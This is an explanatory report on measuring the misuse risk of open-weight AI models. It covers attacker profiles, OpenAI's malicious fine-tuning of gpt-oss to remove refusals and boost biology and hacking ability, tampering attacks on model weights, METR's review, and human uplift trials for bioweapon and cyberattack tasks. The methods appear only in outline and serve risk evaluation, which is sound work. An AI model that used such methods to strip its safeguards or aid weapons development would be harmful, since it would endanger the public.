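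For most open-weight models, it seems safest to assume that every attacker has the best version that somebody would be willing to publish. OpenAI took a similar approach in its gpt-oss study, which assumed an attacker who could retrain the model. There are exceptions. The very largest models are still hard for ordinary users to run, and a state that had trained a model to help its weapons programme would have good reasons to keep it secret.

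### A novice and a funded team with the same model

Suppose a lone novice and a funded team both download the same altered model and attempt a biological attack. The novice has a basic science education, a few hundred dollars and no laboratory. The team has ten members, including trained biologists, with a year, $1 million and its own laboratory. The percentages below are invented, and each is the chance of completing a stage after completing the earlier ones.

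| Stage | Novice, without → with the model | Team, without → with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 50% → 90% | 90% → 95% |
| Acquiring | 10% → 15% | 60% → 65% |
| Producing | 2% → 5% | 30% → 45% |
| Delivering | 20% → 25% | 50% → 55% |
| Whole attack | 0.02% → 0.17% | 8% → 15% |

The model removes most of the novice's difficulty with planning, because it can explain the science and organise the work. It can't provide a laboratory, and a supplier that screens its customers can still turn the novice away. Production remains the hardest stage because much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and can't learn it fully from instructions. Zhang cites research that identifies tacit skill as a binding constraint on past weapons programmes. If the model helped the novice only with planning, the chance of a complete attack would rise from 0.02% to 0.036%.

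The team already has people, premises and money. Its remaining obstacles are technical failures, coordinating ten people in secret, and delivery, where a model's advice may be hard to test. The model is most useful to this team for working out why an experiment failed.

The model multiplies the novice's chance of success by more than eight and the team's by slightly less than two. But it raises the team's chance by about seven percentage points and the novice's by only 0.15 of a point. The model would add as many successful attacks through novices as through teams if about 48 novices tried for every team that did. The actual ratio of novices to teams that would try is a separate question.

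In a network intrusion, the novice would have fewer obstacles left because a capable model can carry out many of the stages itself. They would still need enough computing power to run it, a target worth attacking, and a way to profit without being caught. A funded team might gain more from attacking many targets at once. It isn't obvious who gains most. Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern across their nine cyber scenarios, with AI helping weaker attackers more in some and stronger attackers more in others.

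### Do imagined attackers give false precision?

One fair objection is that all these people are made up. Zhang's 29 tiers allow 12,500 profiles, and a developer could test only a handful, chosen by judgement. The dollar limits are less solid than they look, because most of the plots behind them had nothing to do with biological weapons or AI. Attackers also change, since a novice can hire someone, join a group or become more skilled.

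Zhang's examples show how uncertain the scoring can be. He describes the radicalised researcher as having minimal experience with AI beyond consumer apps, but places this person in the tier for people who run their own models. He says the criminal group rents its infrastructure, but places it in the tier for attackers who own their infrastructure. Two evaluators may well disagree about a real attacker's tier, since even the taxonomy's designer made debatable choices for attackers he invented.

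Every test assumes an attacker, even if evaluators don't describe one. They must set a time limit, choose the tools and decide how many tries to allow, and each choice fits some attackers better than others. If they don't state which attacker they had in mind, two companies can appear to measure the same risk when they are measuring different ones. Zhang compares this with ratings of companies' environmental and social records, where six agencies chose different things to measure and the correlations between their ratings ranged from only 0.38 to 0.71. He wants developers to fill in an attacker profile before they run a test, so that they can't choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results. Developers don't have to agree with each other on the attacker, and they can give a range of tiers where they are unsure.

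RAND makes a similar case for its simpler scale, arguing that readers can adjust the assumptions to the attackers they worry about because the scale states what each tier can do. Murray and colleagues publish their illustrative figures partly so that experts can see where they disagree.

The reply gives a convincing reason to state assumptions, but stating them doesn't make the estimates more accurate. A developer that multiplied six uncertain scores to get a risk figure would deserve the criticism. Profiles are more useful for designing tests and for showing which attackers nobody has tested for.

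Evidence about real groups can also correct a developer's assumptions about attackers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist group in northeast Nigeria. They said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to operate captured weapons, make bombs deadlier, study failed attacks and learn to arm drones. These are former fighters' recollections, and none of the uses was catastrophic in scale. But Boko Haram is an armed organisation with years of combat experience that used AI to get better at what it already did, which makes it different from both a lone novice and a team of scientists. A developer that has written down its assumed attackers can check whether any of them resembles this group.

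## How is the most a model could do for an attacker measured before release?

Once a developer has decided which attackers to worry about, it has to find out what its model could do for them. Testing the version it plans to publish, with refusals in place, tends to understate the risk of an open-weight model, because people who download the weights can train the refusals away, teach the model more about viruses or hacking, and connect it to better tools. The same test makes sense for a hosted model, because everybody will use the tested version.

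OpenAI's gpt-oss is an extreme example of how refusals can hide what a model knows. On a biology test that asked for written answers about the stages of creating a biological weapon, human experts scored about 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, which was good evidence only that its refusals worked. After OpenAI's researchers trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it outscored the experts.

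Evaluators try to bring out the most a model can do, which they call elicitation. They may remove its refusals, train it further, give it a web browser, or let it attempt a task many times.

### Modifying a model in order to test it

Evaluators can attack a model's refusals with clever prompts, but they can't try every prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) explains that the worst behaviour they find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model can produce, and proposes adding "tampering" attacks, which change the model's weights or the signals passing through it as it runs. The researchers found that the success of some tampering attacks correlated with that of prompt attacks they had held out, so tampering can help evaluators find weaknesses in hosted models too.

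Tampering can also damage a model. A version that answers every request but has lost its knowledge of chemistry is of little use to an attacker. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that collects many of these attacks, therefore measures a model's general ability after each modification as well as whether it gives harmful answers.

Some modifications that make a model more capable are very cheap. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent, a model connected to tools and software that let it act step by step. The agent used an open-weight coding model from Alibaba and attempted "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player has to break into a program or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text. The imagined attacker had less than $36 worth of computing time, eight hours on one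 high-end chip, and no help from experts or stronger models.

The researchers tried five ways to improve the agent: giving it more attempts, allowing more steps in each attempt, having the model rewrite its own instructions after a failure, training it on its own successes, and having it redesign the agent's workflow. Within the $36 budget, they raised the score by more than 40% relative to a baseline of 58%. The test used only 36 challenges, from a contest for high-school students, so the gain might be smaller on harder problems. Still, a developer that measured only the agent's average score on a single attempt would have missed the improvement. Rewriting the instructions also worked better than trying again with the same ones, so even a test that allows many attempts can miss easy gains.

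The same reasoning applies to models trained on biological data instead of ordinary text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) assumes that an attacker with the weights will fine-tune such a model on public datasets, so it tests the model after fine-tuning.

### What OpenAI did to gpt-oss

The most detailed public example of this kind of testing is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and three colleagues at OpenAI published in August 2025. They applied a method they called "malicious fine-tuning" to a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, once for biology and once for cybersecurity.

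In testing gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker who understands machine learning, has good training infrastructure, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. That budget is at or above the limit for a crime syndicate on RAND's five-tier scale. OpenAI also assumed the attacker can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, which is reasonable because anyone who could would have little need for gpt-oss.

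The researchers gave the model two kinds of extra training. Both used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens behavior that earns a reward. To remove refusals, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with a little tuning the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

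They then trained the model for each dangerous subject. For biology, they taught it to search the web as it reasoned and trained it on public and in-house datasets. They added a dataset on spotting errors in laboratory procedures because early experiments had shown that models trailed experts most at this task. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with access to a command line, standard security tools and a browser.

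The researchers published only an outline of the method and kept the modified weights private. This avoids giving attackers instructions or a ready-made dangerous model, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the study.

The comparison models were three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI's hosted o3. The biology tests used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to stand in for what an attacker might get by bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", its capability threshold for extra safeguards. In biology, that threshold concerns help for novices. OpenAI was already treating a newer hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so o3 was not the most dangerous system available for comparison.

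### The biology results

OpenAI compared the models with human experts on four main biology tests. The expert scores below come from the paper and the model card, the technical report OpenAI published with the model.

| Test | What it asks | Expert score | Result for fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with the other open-weight models |
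| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on things specialists know but seldom write down | 63% or 80%, depending on the baseline | Between the two baselines, about level with o3 and Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find and fix the error in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | The same for procedures that aren't available online | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, above the other open-weight models |

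The test of tacit knowledge has two expert scores. One is 63%, the 80th-percentile score among the scientists with doctorates who were tested. The other is 80%, the score the group gets when its most common response to each question is taken as its answer. Whether gpt-oss has reached expert level on this test depends on which score a developer chooses.

The paper puts the fine-tuned model one point above o3 on tacit knowledge, while the model card puts o3 first. OpenAI tested slightly different versions for the two documents, and a one-point gap means little. o3 scored higher on the other three tests in both documents.

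SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, contributed four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on these, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio also set longer design tasks and probed the model by hand. According to the model card, SecureBio found that gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers.

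The researchers also tested whether more computing power at the time of use would help. They had the model answer each multiple-choice question many times and took its most common answer, but the scores didn't improve. Voting is one of the few quick ways to benefit from repeated attempts in biology, because checking many answers in a laboratory is slow.

These results indicate only that, in August 2025, a skilled team could turn gpt-oss into a very good source of written biological knowledge, but the model still fell short of experts at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. None of the tests had anyone use the model in a laboratory.

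### The cyber results, and what 367 tries would mean

Malicious fine-tuning improved the model's hacking ability much less. The researchers held back a set of professional-level challenges for the final test, and the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3 on them. Its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error.

The researchers also used five "cyber ranges", simulated networks where the model must chain several steps to complete an attack. They rated four easy and one medium. No model completed any of them without hints. The paper suggests that hints were enough in some cases, but OpenAI reports in the model card that no model succeeded even with hints. The researchers had no human scores for these tests, but they expected a security professional could complete all five ranges and most of the challenges.

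Removing refusals couldn't help much, because the original model had never refused a task in the cyber tests. Browsing didn't help much either. The fine-tuned model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up information that advanced the task only 4% of the time. Most failures came from weaknesses that would hurt an agent at any long task, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too early.

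The researchers tried training the model on successful attempts by a stronger OpenAI model, and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

Finally they asked how far repetition alone could take an attacker. They fitted this curve to the scores on the professional challenges:

Share of challenges solved at least once in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

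Here p is the chance of success on one try, and α describes how independent the tries are, with 1 meaning fully independent. A lower α means that the model tends to fail in the same way each time, so extra tries help less. With an α of 0.5, 367 tries would help only as much as about 19 independent ones.

By extrapolating this curve, the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each challenge to solve 75% of them. That is far beyond the 16 tries per challenge in OpenAI's standard test, so the true number could be very different. The estimate still roughly indicates that the model would need hundreds of tries rather than five or ten.

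Whether hundreds of tries are practical depends on what happens after a failure. A well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws can work on its own computers, where a failed attempt uses only computing time and nobody else sees it. Attacks on live systems may not allow repeated tries. Wei and colleagues give the example of a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords, and point out that an intruder in a network can't reset the target to its original state after a mistake. They therefore measure performance in such settings by success on a single attempt.

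A small chance of detection adds up quickly over hundreds of failures. If each failed attempt has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, an attacker who fails 366 times before succeeding has about a 2.5% chance of getting that far unnoticed. OpenAI's researchers reasonably conclude that needing so many tries would deter people who have to stay hidden.

But as Wei and colleagues note, an attacker can study a target, build a copy of it and practise there before making a live attempt. A criminal gang that doesn't care which company it breaks into could also try hundreds of companies once each. The figure of 367 is therefore most reassuring about an attacker who has to get into one particular, well-watched network and can't rehearse.

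### Weak points in the study

The researchers list many weaknesses in their study, some of which make gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was and others safer.

On the main biology tests, the other open-weight models had neither the fine-tuning nor a browser, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. The researchers had one partial check, Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial research tool they believed was DeepSeek R1 with browsing. They also made a more equal comparison, using the released gpt-oss without a browser, and on most of the biology tests another open-weight model scored at or near its level. The claim that gpt-oss added little to what was already available therefore seems well supported for its time. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, the researchers conclude that the net new harm from the release is "limited".

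The study is less convincing as a measure of how dangerous gpt-oss could become, because tests that don't bring out a model's full abilities make it look safer than it is. The training sets were small and had gaps. The cyber data, for example, covered cryptography puzzles well but included no real-world "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The agent software was basic, even though earlier research had found that agents do better when they can keep track of their progress and delegate work to other agents. The model's worst failures in the cyber tests were of a kind that better agent software might fix.

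The researchers also did not try adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They acknowledge that doing so might have raised the scores further, although they saw little sign that the filtering had made the model worse at biology.

Most of the tests were also harmless proxies. Evaluators have good reason to use these, since a realistic test could itself be dangerous. The developer then has to judge how a proxy score relates to s′ₐ, the attacker's chance of success in the formula for marginal risk. Fixing a mistake in an ordinary laboratory procedure probably draws on some of the same skills as making a pathogen, but nobody knows how many points on such a test correspond to a given increase in s′ₐ.

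The measurements were also noisy. Some confidence intervals were several percentage points wide, especially in the cyber tests, so the study can't reliably rank models that scored within a few points of each other. TroubleshootingBench used 52 questions for its comparison with experts, so each question was worth almost two percentage points. A score also leaves out factors that might matter to an attacker, such as how easy the model is to fine-tune and how often it makes things up.

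### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its methods: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR (2025) published an account of its review that October.

OpenAI set narrow terms for the review, asking METR to recommend improvements to the elicitation or the tests that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before METR published anything. According to METR, the approval process didn't change its conclusions, but METR did remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request.

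METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while the table in METR's account adds up to eight. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth. In response to the recommendations, OpenAI improved the study by correcting a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, adding training data on faulty laboratory procedures, and describing the assumed attacker more clearly.

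OpenAI only partly addressed one urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for deciding when a model counts as High. It replied that it makes a holistic judgement based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning thresholds set in advance. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

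Without the thresholds, outsiders can't tell how close gpt-oss came to High. The fine-tuned model beat the experts on one of the four biology tests, landed between two expert baselines on another, and fell short on the other two. It would count as High if a model only had to beat the lower baseline on two tests, but not if it had to beat experts on all four. OpenAI may well have had a sensible rule, and there is no sign that it changed the rule to suit the result, but readers can't check its most important conclusion, that gpt-oss was below High.

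ProtocolQA shows how much can depend on one test. METR gave it special attention because it was the only one of four earlier biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. OpenAI was advised to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because it was an imperfect measure of real troubleshooting. OpenAI kept it for the fair reason that it measured something the other tests didn't. OpenAI also added TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 again fell short of the experts.

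Across all three reviewers, OpenAI received 22 recommendations and acted on 11. Among those it declined was a recommendation to estimate what an attacker could do by combining models, using a hosted model for the requests it answers and gpt-oss for those it refuses. OpenAI explained that hosted models rarely refuse its harmless proxy questions, so the exercise would reveal little. That is true, but it also means the proxy questions can't measure how much an open-weight model helps with requests that hosted models refuse, which is where it might be most valuable to an attacker.

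The review also left out anyone with more resources than OpenAI's assumed attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The start-up might mean no harm, but anyone could then download a much more capable model. This seems a significant gap because users readily share modified versions.

### What a failed attempt can show

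Suppose evaluators try five ways of improving a model, and its best score is 45%. The model can reach at least 45%, but a sixth method might take it to 70%. The true maximum is the best score over every method that anyone might use, and the evaluators have tried only a few. If one method takes the model past a capability threshold, the evaluators know it can cross that threshold. If none does, the model might be incapable, or they might have missed the method that works. OpenAI similarly describes its cyber results in the model card as likely "lower bounds on model capability".

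Users can modify an open-weight model in an enormous number of ways. Even ordinary fine-tuning involves choosing the data, the length of training and many technical settings, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites evidence that these choices can greatly change the result. Users can also merge the model with another, remove parts of it or train it to imitate a stronger one. Researchers haven't agreed on which of these modifications a worst-case test should include, so a developer could choose the tests that its model is most likely to pass.

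Attackers also have more time than evaluators, who have to stop before the release date. The weights remain available after that, so attackers can use techniques invented later. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) describes another way to make an open-weight model more useful to attackers after release, which is to fine-tune it on harmless-looking answers from a stronger hosted model.

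Failed attempts can still be informative if the evaluators tried hard enough. A failure is more informative if they had better resources than the attackers they are worried about. OpenAI's evaluators did, because few criminals have training systems or biology datasets like OpenAI's. It is also more informative if extra effort had stopped helping. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep increasing the number of tries and steps until the score levels off, and publish evidence that it has.

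By that standard, the gpt-oss results are mixed. In biology, voting over more answers didn't help, which is some evidence that the model was near its limit on those questions. In cybersecurity, further training barely helped, but the score was still rising with more tries, so the researchers had to extrapolate to guess how high it would go. It is reasonable to conclude that a criminal group would have struggled to do much better than OpenAI in August 2025. The results don't establish a permanent limit on what anyone could do with the model, if such a limit exists.

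A reassuring result for gpt-oss can't stand in for a test of a newer open-weight model, because later models are far stronger. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, OpenAI reported 14.9% for gpt-oss-120b without tools. By July 2026, the open-weight GLM 5.2 scored 40.1% on the text-only version, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4% and GLM 5.2 scored 80%. An attacker who fine-tunes one of the later models therefore starts from a much higher level than OpenAI's researchers did.

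Few developers have published a comparable test. *Open Technical Problems* cites gpt-oss as the only known leading open-weight model whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, has since done so for Inkling, an open-weight model released in July 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, early access for four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study to bring out the worst the model could do. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

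That conclusion is plausible, because GLM 5.2 already outscored Inkling on most of the general tests that the company reported. But the company's published account describes versions of Inkling with refusals suppressed, and doesn't mention any extra training in biology or hacking. Removing refusals reveals only the model's existing knowledge, not what a team with a seven-figure budget could add through further training.

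## Do tests with human participants show that models help people do harm?

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss measured the answers that expert evaluators could get from a model. An attacker also has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and carry out the advice. Researchers study that whole process with uplift trials, which compare people who can use a model with similar people who can't.

Results so far are mixed. Models from 2025 helped novices a lot with written biology questions but didn't clearly help them complete a series of laboratory tasks. A trial on hacking found no clear benefit either, though AI agents have since solved the same challenges almost on their own.

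### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit volunteers, such as people with little biology experience, and randomly assign them to work with or without a model. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so a large gap between their results probably comes from the model. If the volunteers chose for themselves, the most determined might all pick the model, and researchers couldn't tell how much of their success came from determination.

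The control group works without the model. Its members can usually search the internet, since an attacker could too, but researchers have to block chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Both groups attempt the same task, and ideally whoever judges the work doesn't know which group a participant was in.

Researchers can then subtract one group's success rate from the other's, or divide one by the other. When few people succeed without the model, the two methods can give opposite impressions, as in these invented results:

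| Task | Success without → with the model | Difference | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 0.1% → 0.5% | 0.4 points | 5 | 4 |
| Moderate | 40% → 60% | 20 points | 1.5 | 200 |

The model looks far more dangerous on the very hard task when success rates are compared by ratio, but it adds many more successes on the moderate task. The formula for added risk uses the difference in success rates, which may not be the same for attackers as for volunteers. If attackers succeed only 1% of the time without help, we shouldn't expect a 20-point gain from an easier task to apply to them. It might be more sensible to assume that the ratio stays the same, though that could also be wrong.

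Some studies report an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On the moderate task, the odds rise from 0.67 to 1.5, an odds ratio of 2.25, although success becomes only 1.5 times as common.

Organisations don't agree on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that RAND researchers have used the term to mean any improvement in human performance, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to mean help with real-world harm, and OpenAI to mean improvements from one model version to the next.

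### Novices answering written questions

RAND's 2024 red-team study, which found no significant benefit from a language model, had small teams plan a biological attack.

Researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley found a much larger effect with newer models (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026). Their study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks that people can do at a computer. Ten participants, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered questions from six of the sets over two months. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and design tasks. The time limit was 90 minutes for a typical virology question and 13 hours for the longest task. People in the AI condition could use several models together, including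 OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

Access to the models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, so they were right roughly three and a half times as often. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about troubleshooting laboratory work, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without. Experts without AI scored 22%, but this comparison favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each question while the experts had 15 to 30. On a test of molecular biology techniques, the experts scored 33% and the novices scored 25%.

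Models didn't help on the longest task, a virology design problem. People without AI scored 58% and people with it scored 53%, a gap that chance could easily produce. The researchers had given everyone the published paper the task was based on, and they suspect this removed much of the advantage of using AI. If so, models help novices partly by finding the right source.

The study has weaknesses as a trial. The ten people who answered most of the questions alternated between working with and without AI, which controls for differences in ability. But the researchers did not randomise the order, and results on six of the eight sets depend on just ten people. They earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also less reason to persist than an attacker would. They also got less help from the models than they could have. On the molecular biology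 test, the best model working alone scored 49%, almost twice the score of novices using models.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI and biology, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with harmless materials in place of dangerous ones (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

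Participants received goals but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Everyone could search the internet and had four hours of training in using AI. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These results are about equally consistent with AI models cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI models multiplying it by 2.6.

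The trial had so little precision because the tasks were harder than expected. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates it observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. That result deserves some caution because the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the added risk of a false positive. When they divided the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated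 that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the fact, to make up for the low completion rates.

Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified the DNA work and set each task separately, so no participant had to complete a project from beginning to end. The results therefore don't show that about one novice in 15 can make a virus without AI.

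### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Scientists disagree about how much of laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. If most of it does, a model that answers written questions well may still be of little help in the lab. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person.

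Some of Active Site's evidence supports this. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models also formed a lower opinion of them, while those without access grew more convinced that AI would have helped.

But if tacit knowledge were the main barrier, novices should have struggled most with growing cells. That task takes sterile technique and an eye for whether cells look healthy, which scientists traditionally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants without AI managed it. They had much more trouble with DNA assembly. On that task, the models often got explicit information wrong, recommending the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Novices had little basis for catching these errors, though an expert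 might have.

This matters for the forecast because newer models will probably make fewer explicit errors, while tacit skill may take longer to teach. Lack of tacit skill could also become less of a barrier if people learned to show a model what they were doing. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image. The Los Alamos team tried an AI that handled video and voice, but its rough interface added to their problems.

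Specialists were poor judges of what novices could do. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, collected predictions of the trial's results from 77 people in advance. The median virologist expected 30% of participants to complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. The median "superforecaster", someone with a record of accurate predictions, expected 8% and 16%. Both groups overestimated how much models would help, but the virologists were much further off about how well the novices would do, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it was to learn.

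### Novices attempting cyberattacks

Hackers don't need a laboratory, so a model's knowledge might help them more directly. AISI commissioned RAND to test this in a randomised trial with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half the participants access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and asked everyone to attempt three simulated multi-step attacks.

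Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. However, most estimates of uplift for complete attacks were not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions. RAND's researchers call this "onboarding" uplift: AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to keep going.

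The hosted models' safeguards probably hindered some participants. Half of those with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of that half had to follow up at least three times. Someone using an open-weight model with its refusals removed wouldn't lose time to them, so the trial may understate what such a person could do.

The results also went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Participants in the original trial had eight hours and a chatbot. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge.

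This follow-up had no human participants, and its simulated targets had no defenders. It still changes how to read the first result, because the novices had struggled to turn a chatbot's advice into action, and an agent removes most of that work. For cyberattacks that an agent can carry out alone, testing the agent may now be more informative than testing the people using it.

All three studies relied mainly on hosted models, so applying their results to open-weight models requires a further inference. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that recent open-weight models match hosted models released four to seven months earlier. RAND's agents ran on models that Anthropic released in February 2026, so if that gap held, open-weight models would have matched them between about June and September 2026. In biology, Active Site's trial comes closest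 to the open-weight case because it switched off the safety classifiers. But its participants used standard models, whereas an attacker could download one with further training in virology.

### How design choices change the result

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 specialists who had run uplift studies, with a median of 110 participants. Interviews can't measure how far each design choice shifts a result, but the specialists described several ways in which it could:

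| Design choice | Possible effect on measured uplift |
|---|---|
| What the control group may use | Better tools for the control group shrink the gap, and ordinary software contains more AI every year |
| How well participants use AI | Complete beginners may gain little from a model that would help them after six months of practice |
| How researchers prevent cheating | Control participants who secretly use AI make uplift look smaller |
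| Whether the model stays the same | A provider can change a hosted model mid-study, for example so that it refuses more |
| What participants expect of AI | People know whether they have a model, and their expectations may affect how they work |
| Which route to harm the task covers | A model that doesn't help with one route may help with another |

Active Site dealt with some of these problems by blocking AI tools on the control group's devices and network. In a survey at the end, four of the 76 control participants admitted to using AI occasionally, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions. But participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 near the end of the study, so the trial didn't measure one fixed set of models. Researchers who test an open-weight model can avoid this by using the same copy throughout.

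Incentives are harder to get right. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that they may greatly affect performance. A bonus might make volunteers try harder, but it can't make them as persistent as someone who has wanted revenge for years.

### From volunteers to unknown users

Volunteers differ from attackers in ways that can make a trial understate or overstate the risk. Active Site's participants had eight weeks and couldn't study at night or recruit help, whereas an attacker might do both and work for years. But an attacker also has to find a laboratory, buy materials without arousing suspicion and keep the project secret. A trial that leaves out these obstacles will probably overstate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, even if it measures the model's effect on laboratory work perfectly.

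The average participant may also be the wrong person to study. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), competitors who knew little about hacking but were skilled with AI achieved competitive scores, while those with intermediate hacking skills who were new to AI solved few challenges. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since skill can't be assigned at random. Active Site, by contrast, found that neither earlier experience with models nor heavier use of them predicted success at growing cells.

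If a few users gain far more than the rest, a small trial could easily miss them. Suppose that 2% of people can use a model well enough to raise their chance of success from 5% to 55%, and that it makes no difference for everyone else. The average success rate would rise by one percentage point. A group of 77 would contain one or two of these people on average, and about one time in five it would contain none. If a million people downloaded the model, about 20,000 of them would gain this much.

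Novice trials also leave out trained biologists. METR (2026), in an article by a co-author of the Active Site study, points out that the trial directly addressed only one threat, a novice learning to do laboratory work. The article recommends trials with expert teams, which are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

### How many participants would be enough?

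Even a perfectly designed trial can miss a modest effect if it is too small. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

Here p is the success rate without the model and q is the rate with it. The number 7.85 comes from two common choices, a 5% risk of a false alarm if the model has no effect and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

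| Success without → with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% → 40% | About 80 |
| 5% → 10% | About 430 |
| 1% → 3% | About 770 |
| 1% → 2% | About 2,300 |

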